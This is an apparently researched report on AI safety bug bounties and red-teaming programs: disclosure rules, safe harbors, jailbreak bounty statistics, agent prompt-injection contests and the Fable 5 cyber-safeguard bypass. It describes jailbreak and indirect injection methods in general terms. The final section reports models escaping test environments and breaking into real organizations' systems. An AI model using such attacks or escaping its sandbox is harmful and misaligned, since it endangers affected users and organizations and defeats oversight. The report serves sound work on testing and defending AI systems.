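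Safety reports are easier to fake than most security reports because the evidence is often just text. An AI model can generate a shocking conversation as easily as a description of a nonexistent bug. OpenAI can check reports about agents fairly well, since staff can load the page containing the attack and count how often it works. They can't test a report about months of harmful conversations this way. They could compare the transcript with the company's own records, if those still exist, but would then have to read hundreds of messages to judge what went wrong.

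If OpenAI copied GitHub's limits for its safety program, the cap on submissions would do little harm, because a nurse who notices that ChatGPT gives dangerous advice about one drug needs to send only one report. The two-level pay scale would be a worse fit. It pays more to people who find flaws regularly, so someone like the nurse, who reports a single serious harm from her own profession, would always get the lower rate.

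## Who may take part and what they may publish

Anyone can report a hijacked agent to OpenAI or a malicious calendar invitation to Google, and can usually write about it once the company has had time to fix the flaw. But developers choose who may compete for universal jailbreak bounties, and participants must keep nearly everything they learn secret.

### Getting in

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is public and takes reports through Bugcrowd, although the announcement invites researchers to "apply". Google takes reports through an online form. The February 2025 version of its general bounty rules excludes people on sanctions lists or in sanctioned places, such as Iran and North Korea, and Google no longer pays anyone in Russia. Researchers can stay off Google's public leaderboard, but they must give contact details to get paid. They test the ordinary product, and Google advises them to open a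 separate account for testing.

OpenAI asks applicants to its biology bounty for their name, affiliation and experience, and requires them to have a ChatGPT account already. In the GPT-5.5 round, it also invited people from a vetted list of "trusted bio red-teamers". Applicants it did not accept for the first group could still be accepted for later ones. Anthropic invites successful applicants through HackerOne. They must open their Claude account with a HackerOne email alias, which presumably helps Anthropic tell its testers from real attackers.

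Accepted testers get the secret questions, and free model access at Anthropic, but neither company's public page promises feedback on failed attempts.

Vetting makes sense in biology because a tester who succeeds gets detailed answers to dangerous questions. But asking applicants for an affiliation may put off talented people who don't have one, including self-taught hobbyists who may be better at breaking chatbots than a professor of virology.

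Connections may also affect who gets in. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) described a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programs, and that others might never hear back. This evidence came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, which the paper acknowledged were an imperfect sample. It proposed letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers instead, with each institution responsible for any misuse by the people it approved. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. A university could also vet biology testers, but the developer would have to trust its checks.

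OpenAI also runs a network of vetted red-teamers, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI commissions each project and decides whom to assign, and some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. In a public bounty, by contrast, researchers choose which product to test and how long to spend on it. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, also reported plans for a security sprint with outside researchers.

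### What testers may publish

Google has the most permissive disclosure rules of the three companies. "We buy bugs, not silence," Brown and Jaycox wrote, and confirmed that this applies to AI flaws. To get a reward, researchers must give Google reasonable notice and time to fix a flaw, but Google doesn't try to control what they publish afterwards. It often comments on drafts that researchers choose to share. Someone who publishes too early will usually lose the reward, although Google considers each case separately.

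OpenAI keeps more control over publication. Under a 2024 version of its security rules, researchers had to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI authorized their release. OpenAI aimed to do so within 90 days of receiving the report, but researchers still needed permission if it took longer. The safety program's rules largely match the security program's, so its researchers should probably expect a similar wait.

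The 2024 rules did not explicitly exempt reports that OpenAI rejected from confidentiality. If the same rule applies to safety reports, the researcher whose recipe page hijacked an agent in only 3 of 20 attempts might earn nothing and still need OpenAI's permission to warn the public. Companies should release researchers from confidentiality when they reject a report, unless publication would put people in danger.

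The private bounties are much stricter. Anthropic's testers sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say that the program exists and that they take part in it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not reveal the questions, classifier details, information about the models, other testers' names, or any jailbreak, even a fixed one. The NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and the continuing program also requires an NDA.

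| Program | Who can take part | What testers may publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's public bounties | Anyone who follows the rules | Details after OpenAI authorizes release, under the 2024 security rules |
| Google's bounties | Anyone, with exceptions for sanctions | Details after reasonable notice to Google |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Applicants and invited testers whom OpenAI accepts | No prompts, answers or findings, under the GPT-5.5 terms |
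| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Only the program's existence and their own participation, unless Anthropic consents |

In the policy that CyberScoop quoted, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish ordinary security vulnerabilities and asks only to coordinate the timing. By contrast, researchers who get past its biology classifier might never be able to explain publicly how they did it.

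Anthropic may use, store, share or publish anything its testers submit, indefinitely. It could publish a research paper describing a method that the tester is not allowed to disclose, even in a job application.

The NDA could also prevent a tester from warning another developer. If a tester finds a universal jailbreak for Claude, collects $35,000, and then discovers that it also works on ChatGPT, she would need Anthropic's permission to tell OpenAI, which might pay her another $50,000. Anthropic's terms allow it to share the method with other developers, and it ought to promise to do so whenever a jailbreak threatens their models.

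### Protection for testers

Jailbreak researchers usually have to break a company's terms of use, which forbid the outputs they are trying to get. The company could close their accounts or sue them. In the United States, it might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, or under a section of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections.

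Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarized existing images. They argued that fear of such penalties pushes researchers toward less sensitive subjects and leads some to share their findings only with close contacts.

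"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" asked companies to offer both a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company would agree not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under the technical one, it would try not to penalize their accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it suspended one by mistake. A researcher may need both, since a promise not to sue does little for someone who has lost the account she needs for her work.

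After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include research on model safety. Its 2024 rules denied that protection to anyone who used threats or extortion.

Google's February 2025 rules contain no safe harbor clause. Under these rules, researchers must not break any law, and Google might not restore an account it disables because of their tests. However, its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, so a jailbreak for research doesn't automatically violate that policy.

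Anthropic permits its bounty testers to attack the model. In 2024, however, both Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected most strongly to this discretion, which would let a company judge the motives of a researcher who had embarrassed it.

HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's program, has since offered companies a better standard, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched on January 20, 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). It covers tests of model behavior, including attempts to bypass safeguards. Companies that adopt it promise to take no legal action against researchers and to support them if third parties make claims over authorized work. According to HackerOne, a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw the protection retroactively.

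HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but companies must opt in to the version for AI research. Adopting it doesn't change a program's scope, so a company can protect jailbreak researchers without agreeing to pay them. The safe harbor concerns legal action, so companies would still need a separate promise not to close researchers' accounts.

A company can waive only its own legal claims against researchers. When someone tests a connector, OpenAI can't waive the claims of the company whose service it connects to, and no company can waive criminal law. In 2022, the US Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the computer fraud law, but Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Tests that produce sexual images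 of children are especially risky because possessing the evidence can be a crime.

New state laws have not filled these gaps. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten bills on advanced AI, four of which had become law. The bills don't penalize researchers, but they also lack a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an advanced model. Disclose.io infers that developers who must plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks have one more reason to refuse ambiguous requests. A researcher who asks a model to help build a harmless test of prompt injection might then get a refusal. Connecticut's law reduces this problem by defining a cyberattack as unauthorized access, which excludes authorized tests.

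A broad safe harbor might also give attackers an excuse. Longpre and colleagues answered that protection would depend on what people did, and that anyone who broke the disclosure rules would lose it. This is convincing for research on bias or bad advice to distressed users, but less so for biological weapons, because someone who gets dangerous instructions still has them after a company decides he acted in bad faith. Developers have good reason to require advance approval for biology testers, but little reason to require it for most other safety research.

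### CVE entries and shared reports

OpenAI can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. It publishes the entries with related advisories and credits researchers by name or alias if they wish. Its policy excludes jailbreaks and other model safety findings, so they get no entry.

Many of OpenAI's security flaws don't get an entry either. OpenAI generally assigns numbers only to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its own servers. A serious flaw in the Codex app on a user's computer could qualify, while a missing permission check on ChatGPT's servers generally would not. This distinction is sensible because users may need to update an app themselves but can't update OpenAI's servers.

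A developer can often respond to a jailbreak on its servers too, by retraining a classifier, so the lack of a CVE number matters less than the lack of a comparable public record. Suppose a hospital builds a chatbot for patients on a model that people could jailbreak for two weeks in June. The hospital would want to check its conversations from those weeks, but it might never find out that the model had been vulnerable.

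*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. It found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a flaw could affect several companies' models. Many researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. Researchers who found a flaw in several models had to fill in a different form for each developer. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven fields, while one from the research organization MITRE had 53.

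Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a common form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. It produces a report in a standard format, which the researcher can download or send to any number of developers, security agencies and public databases at once. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report by default. The form accepts every kind of flaw, including ones with no attacker. The sister who worried about her brother's nightly conversations with ChatGPT could therefore use it, but OpenAI would still decide whether to act on her report.

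FLARE-AI builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and coauthors on how outsiders should report AI flaws. HackerOne lists the same paper among the recommendations its AI safe harbor follows. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on FLARE-AI, and Jaycox, who co-wrote Google's review of its AI bounty, also co-wrote the FLARE-AI paper. The tool was still an early demonstration when that paper appeared, and its effect on the number of reports or the speed of fixes had yet to be studied.

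Sharing a report more widely also creates more chances for a leak. A researcher with a biology jailbreak should send it only to the developers whose models it works on, and perhaps to a trusted coordinator. A report about biased travel advice could safely go to a public database.

### What has to stay secret

A working biology jailbreak is dangerous to publish because anyone who reads it can try it the same day. OpenAI gives a similar reason for keeping security flaws confidential until it has fixed them. The danger can last longer with jailbreaks, because a variant may still work after the fix and the method may work on other companies' models. Anthropic therefore has a good reason to keep even some fixed jailbreaks secret. Developers should also keep their question lists secret, since they may want to reuse them.

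But this argument doesn't justify keeping the basic figures secret. Suppose a developer announced that 60 testers had spent 2,000 hours on its biology bounty, that two of them had found universal jailbreaks, and that it had blocked both within nine days. Nobody could reconstruct an attack from these figures, but customers and regulators would learn how hard skilled people had tried and how quickly the developer had responded.

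Similar figures are already public, including the number of security vulnerabilities OpenAI has rewarded, Google's count of AI reports and Anthropic's estimate of the hours testers spent on its first universal jailbreak bounty.

A developer can fairly wait until a weakness is fixed before announcing a successful jailbreak, since the announcement could encourage attackers to look for it. That does not justify permanently withholding the number of successful jailbreaks. Attackers would learn little from that number, because OpenAI has already said that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type. A developer may also fear that honest figures would make its model look worse than a competitor's. This is an understandable but commercial reason for secrecy, and developers could reduce the problem by agreeing to publish the same figures on the same schedule.

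Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offers a reasonable compromise in its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It treats universal jailbreaks like security vulnerabilities. It generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to allow more time for a fix. It may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, such as instructions for making dangerous biological materials, and may warn other developers whose models could have the same flaw.

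Transluce handles other behavior problems, such as manipulation or bad mental health advice, case by case. For example, it may publish immediately if that would help people choose a safer product. It may also withhold advance notice from developers that offer no safe harbor or have a record of retaliating against researchers, which gives developers a reason to treat researchers fairly. The policy exempts work under a binding NDA, so a developer that grants Transluce special access can still require it to keep its findings secret.

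## What the bounties have found and how to read an empty result

Anthropic has published detailed results for its universal jailbreak bounties, including rounds that nobody won. OpenAI's announcements of its biology bounties include rules and prizes but no results. A round without a winner is good news for the developer, but it doesn't prove that the system has no weaknesses, because 1,000 attackers may find one that 183 testers missed.

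### Two months without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic received 800 applications for its first universal jailbreak bounty and invited 405 people based on their availability, experience and ethical judgment. They included professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers. Anthropic counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. In two months, testers submitted 113 reports. None described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions, even though an answer counted if it had at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

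Nine reports answered more than six questions by that standard. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best tester reached six only by combining several reports.

Anthropic usually describes the effort as more than 3,000 hours, which is the low end of its estimate. Its average estimate, based on usage logs and a survey of testers, was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for survey answers, or about $20 an hour at the average estimate. A single full award of $15,000 would have been about $3 an hour, but Anthropic also paid for partial success.

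Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by defeating the classifiers. A language model scored each answer against a list of expected facts, so a long, rambling answer could score points without being very useful. Anthropic therefore thinks the scores often overstated how helpful the answers were. The payment rules may have had the opposite effect, because testers earned their money once an answer had half the expected detail. Some might have found stronger attacks if they had been paid to keep going.

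One report appeared to win. Anthropic traced it to an error in how it had connected the classifier to the model, which let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and did not count it as a defeat for the classifiers. That was fair for a research paper on classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed. The error was also a discrete flaw with an obvious fix, the kind of problem best suited to an ordinary bug bounty.

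### Four winners in a week

In the public demo of February 2025, nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did so in the last two. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count seems to leave out anyone who failed there.

Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova won $20,000 as a team for the first universal jailbreak. Valen Tagliabue won $10,000 for being the first to clear every level. Andres Aldana and Hunter Senft-Grupp also cleared every level, Senft-Grupp with the method Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic had not promised either of them anything but paid them the remaining $25,000 of the $55,000 total. Tagliabue and Aldana each used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge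 Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

The automated grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. Most users tried again, and Anthropic regraded the two people who had got stuck on the last level, so these errors probably did not change the number of winners.

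| | Private bounty, 2024 | Public demo, February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 183 active testers | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months | 3,700 hours over one week |
| Safeguard | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Apparently a later version with far fewer refusals |
| Questions | Ten, on CBRN weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | For most of the program, one retry after learning which answers had passed | Automated grading of each attempt |
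| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The demo was easier partly because it had fewer questions and participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough. An attacker with no grader would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

Luck could also explain why testers found a universal jailbreak only in the demo. If they found one per 3,700 hours on average, as they did in the demo, they would still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The prototype was probably harder to beat because it refused so much, but the two results are weak evidence of that.

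### Later rounds

In January 2026, Anthropic published figures for four more systems, all tested with eight questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| Classifiers | Model protected | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for input and output | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
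| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Two-stage system using the model's internal activity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The figures for Sonnet 3.7 probably come from the private round of May 2025, which tested the same model. Testers reported that the four universal jailbreaks took them an average of 27 hours each. A total of several thousand hours can therefore overstate how hard a system is to break, because most of those hours are spent by people who fail. Someone with the right idea may need less than a working week. The universal jailbreak against the next system took 100 hours.

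Some of the testers' attacks exploited the fact that one classifier read only the user's input and the other only the model's answer, so Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer in the context of the question. This took 50% more compute to run. Anthropic then added a lightweight first check so that only suspicious conversations reach it. During a month of trials on real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% in compute.

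Anthropic also changed the bounty by giving testers retired questions and their grading rubrics, which it found improved the reports. It replaced four of the eight questions, shifted money from narrower attacks to universal ones, and added a bonus for especially detailed answers.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. When Anthropic tried two on Opus 4, the model's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who got past the classifiers might therefore get worse advice than an unguarded model would give. But the gap between the two methods suggests that somebody could find another that reduces capability less.

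The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, about one per 198,000 attempts, but one finding is too few to rank it reliably. If it were as weak as the two-stage system before it, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the Sonnet 3.7 system's much higher rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but they aren't, because testers reuse attacks that nearly worked. Anthropic's other evidence for the new design, including tests on thousands of recorded attacks, matters more than the difference between one vulnerability and two.

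### What OpenAI has reported

In its announcements of the biology bounties, OpenAI does not say how many people took part or whether anyone won. It could have reported on the earlier rounds in its July 2026 notice, but it announced only the continuing program and its terms. The doubled reward doesn't reveal the outcome either, because OpenAI might have raised it to attract more people after nobody won, or to find the next weakness after somebody did.

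This silence is less informative than an empty result. Anthropic published the number of testers and their hours for its first bounty, so readers can estimate how rare success was. Without those figures, even an announcement that nobody had won would mean little, since only a few people might have tried for a few hours.

OpenAI has not published a review describing the flaws that the Safety Bug Bounty rewarded or the fixes that followed. A count of rewards, such as the two that Quinn found on Bugcrowd, can't show whether researchers are finding hijacked agents, ban evasion or something else.

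### The arithmetic of zero

If n testers each independently have the same chance p of breaking a system, the chance that all of them fail is (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the largest p still reasonably compatible with an empty result. For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For Anthropic's 183 active testers, the 95% upper bound is 1.6%. If each tester's chance of success had been higher than that, an empty result would have occurred less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true chance is below 1.6%. That probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

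| True chance for each person | Chance that all 183 testers fail | Chance that at least one of 1,000 attackers succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 83% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | More than 99.9% |
| 1.6% | 5% | More than 99.9% |
| 3% | 0.4% | More than 99.9% |

If each tester had a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, Anthropic would have had about a one-in-six chance of seeing none. But 1,000 similar attackers would almost certainly include someone who found one, and that person could post it for the rest to use. To bring the upper bound on each tester's chance down to 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 testers, all of whom failed.

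By the same method, when exactly one of n people succeeds, the 95% upper bound is about 4.7/n, or 1.4% for the demo's 339 participants. This is slightly lower than the bound from the test that produced no universal jailbreak, even though the demo produced one. The two tests provide almost the same statistical evidence, although one could have been reported as hackers breaking the system and the other as nobody being able to.

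Hours may be a better unit than people, since one tester might send 15 queries and another might work every evening for two months. With no success in 4,720 hours, the upper bound on the success rate is about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. Ten people working full time would work 1,600 hours in four weeks.

### When testers differ from attackers

The arithmetic assumes that testers work independently, that they are as skilled as the attackers, and that the system stays the same, but none of these assumptions is quite true.

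Testers who read the same forums will try many of the same methods. If 183 testers are only as varied as 60 independent ones, the upper bound rises from 1.6% to 5%. Testers competing for a prize also have little reason to share half-finished ideas, while attackers working as a group can combine theirs.

If the testers were a random sample of attackers, the bound would apply to attackers' average success rate, even if their skill varied. But Anthropic selected its testers partly for their experience, which probably made them better than most people who might want to misuse a chatbot. The best jailbreakers, however, may have had more profitable work than competing for $15,000. The average can also be low even if a few attackers usually succeed. If one attacker in 1,000 has a 90% chance of success and the others have none, the average is only 0.09%.

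A bounty's testers can miss jailbreaks that others find. Participants in Anthropic's bounty found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts on its two-stage system. Experts working outside the bounty then found several, although Anthropic says this took substantial effort and automated tools. The empty result was accurate about the participants, but it did not mean that the system had no universal jailbreaks.

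The easiest assumption to check is that the system hasn't changed. Anthropic's first result comes from a prototype, so the 1.6% bound doesn't apply to the classifiers that replaced it. Even when a developer doesn't change its safeguards, people invent new attacks after the bounty closes.

Some differences favor the developer. A real attacker gets less help than Anthropic gave its testers and may lose their account after a few suspicious conversations. The 1.6% figure is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary attacker, but it may be far too optimistic for a well-funded team with its own software.

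### Contests to hijack agents

Open contests on agents have produced thousands of successful attacks, enough to compare models by how often they fail. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest contest with published results. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran it from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Contestants competed for a share of $171,800 by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated settings, without knowing which model they were attacking. In one setting, they tried to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Automated judges assessed the results, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

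Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper reports a higher average success rate, 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions instead of individual attempts. By that measure, direct attacks by the user succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks through planted text 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. These figures support OpenAI's decision to make third-party prompt injection the main clause of its agent category.

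Every model failed in every kind of task it faced. The organizers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of settings after one attack per setting, and most failed in nearly all settings after ten. The test was severe because each attack had already worked on some model.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor contest in late 2025 that concentrated on indirect attacks. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. In most settings, a contestant had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user in its final reply. For example, an agent might mark an urgent email as read and then leave it out of a summary of the inbox. About 272,000 attempts produced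 8,648 successes, or 3.2%. This rate isn't comparable with the earlier contest's 3.4%, because the models, tasks and rules were all different.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants broke Gemini in all 37 settings included in the final results and Opus in 13 of them. If the organizers had recorded only whether anyone succeeded, as a bounty for the first universal jailbreak does, all 13 models would have had the same result, even though attacks worked 17 times as often on Gemini as on Opus.

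These rates don't predict how often real attackers will succeed. Contestants could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually have to guess both, but they can target thousands of agents at once.

The contest also offers evidence on two of the assumptions behind calculating what a result of zero implies. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks. Skill was very uneven. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 settings and on nine models. Whether a bounty finds anything may depend heavily on whether one such person enters.

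### Attacks that work on several models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyze the data, highlighted the same one-way pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The 2025 contest had also shown this pattern, along with shared weaknesses among models from the same developer.

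The pattern strengthens the case for letting bounty testers warn other companies. A tester who breaks the most resistant model probably has a method that works on competitors' models, and those competitors most need to hear about it. However, only 44 of the rerun attacks came from Opus, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Attacks transferred between models less easily in *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle payments. At its middle levels of difficulty, researchers replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models, and none caused an unauthorized payment on more than five of them. The two results are compatible because Dziemian and colleagues reran only attacks that had already succeeded, while most of the attacks in *APort Vault* failed on every model. Of the 83 that worked on at least one model, 40 also worked on a second. Switching to another model may therefore stop a particular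 attack, but it is a poor general defense.

The reruns also bear on OpenAI's 50% rule. Many attacks failed when the researchers retried them on the same model they had broken, but at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. The typical winning attack on an OpenAI model would therefore have been near or above the minimum for a reward, though many individual attacks would have fallen short.

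Gray Swan kept running the indirect contest through August 2026. The AI developer Reflection says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in the form customers use. Testing them in that form removes one of the main differences between a contest and real life. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge on October 20, apparently the same event, but the notice came too early to include results.

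Human contestants may no longer be the strongest attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. Researchers took the settings from the 2025 indirect contest and replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by GPT-Red, which succeeded substantially more often. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than human testers in general, and the comparison was somewhat uneven because the people could not revise their attacks for the new test. But an attacker with a similar tool could make far more attempts than a part-time volunteer, so results from a bounty with only human participants would be weak evidence of that attacker's chances.

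## What crowdsourced testing misses

Bounty hunters mostly attack released products and look for the flaws that the rules reward. They can miss failures that fall outside the bounty's scope, involve no attacker, cause harm that appears only across many conversations, or occur in models that outsiders can't access. Some people who find a flaw would also rather use it than report it.

### The Fable 5 bypass

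Before releasing Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic ran a bounty in which testers spent more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one despite having only a short time with the model. Another outside partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques to ask Fable 5 for help with cyberattacks, and the model never complied. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the total testing effort, including work by its own staff and the US government, at thousands of hours.

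Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past the cyber safeguards by presenting their request as ordinary defensive work. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without approval. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

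The bounty was a poor test for this kind of flaw. Anthropic reported only that testers had found no universal jailbreak, and Amazon's method was narrow.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks. At the time, OpenAI's private bounty for GPT-5.6 covered only biology, not cyberattacks.

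### The dispute over severity

US officials treated Amazon's finding as a threat to national security. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the controls by fixing the flaw or pausing access. The two sides also disagreed about how much warning Anthropic got. An administration official described hours of talks early on June 12, while a source at Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes to take the models down in a 1 p.m. call that included no details of the threat.

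Anthropic replied that the method exposed nothing special about Fable 5. It later found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She wrote in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used flaws that were already public or planted for the test. In her view, they had not bypassed anything. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to help with this work without making it worse at defense. CyberScoop reported that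 dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

The comparison with weaker models is the best public evidence on severity, and it favors Anthropic. But the flaws in the report were easy to find, so weaker models' success with them doesn't show what the same method would have gotten from Fable 5 on harder code, where Fable 5 was better than its rivals. That uncertainty was a good reason for the government to ask for more tests, but a weak reason for a 90-minute deadline. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

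Moussouris had also predicted that any fix would hinder defenders, and the new classifier did so by raising more false alarms. Requests it flags go to an older model, Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objected that attackers can use other models, while most defenders will never qualify for Mythos 5.

### A severity scale and an unpaid channel

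After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff add up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
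- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated level 0 regardless of the other scores. Staff may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would rate 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

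If Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding is right, the finding would probably also rate 0. But the scale would not have settled the argument in June, because the officials and Anthropic disagreed about the very thing the first score measures. Someone other than the developer has to run the comparison with existing tools for a shared scale to work.

Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promised a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use the HackerOne channel without signing an NDA, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. This makes narrow jailbreaks easier to report, but Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the channel's openness to the pressure on Anthropic after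 the shutdown, since Anthropic's biology program remains closed.

### Misbehavior without an attacker

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations.

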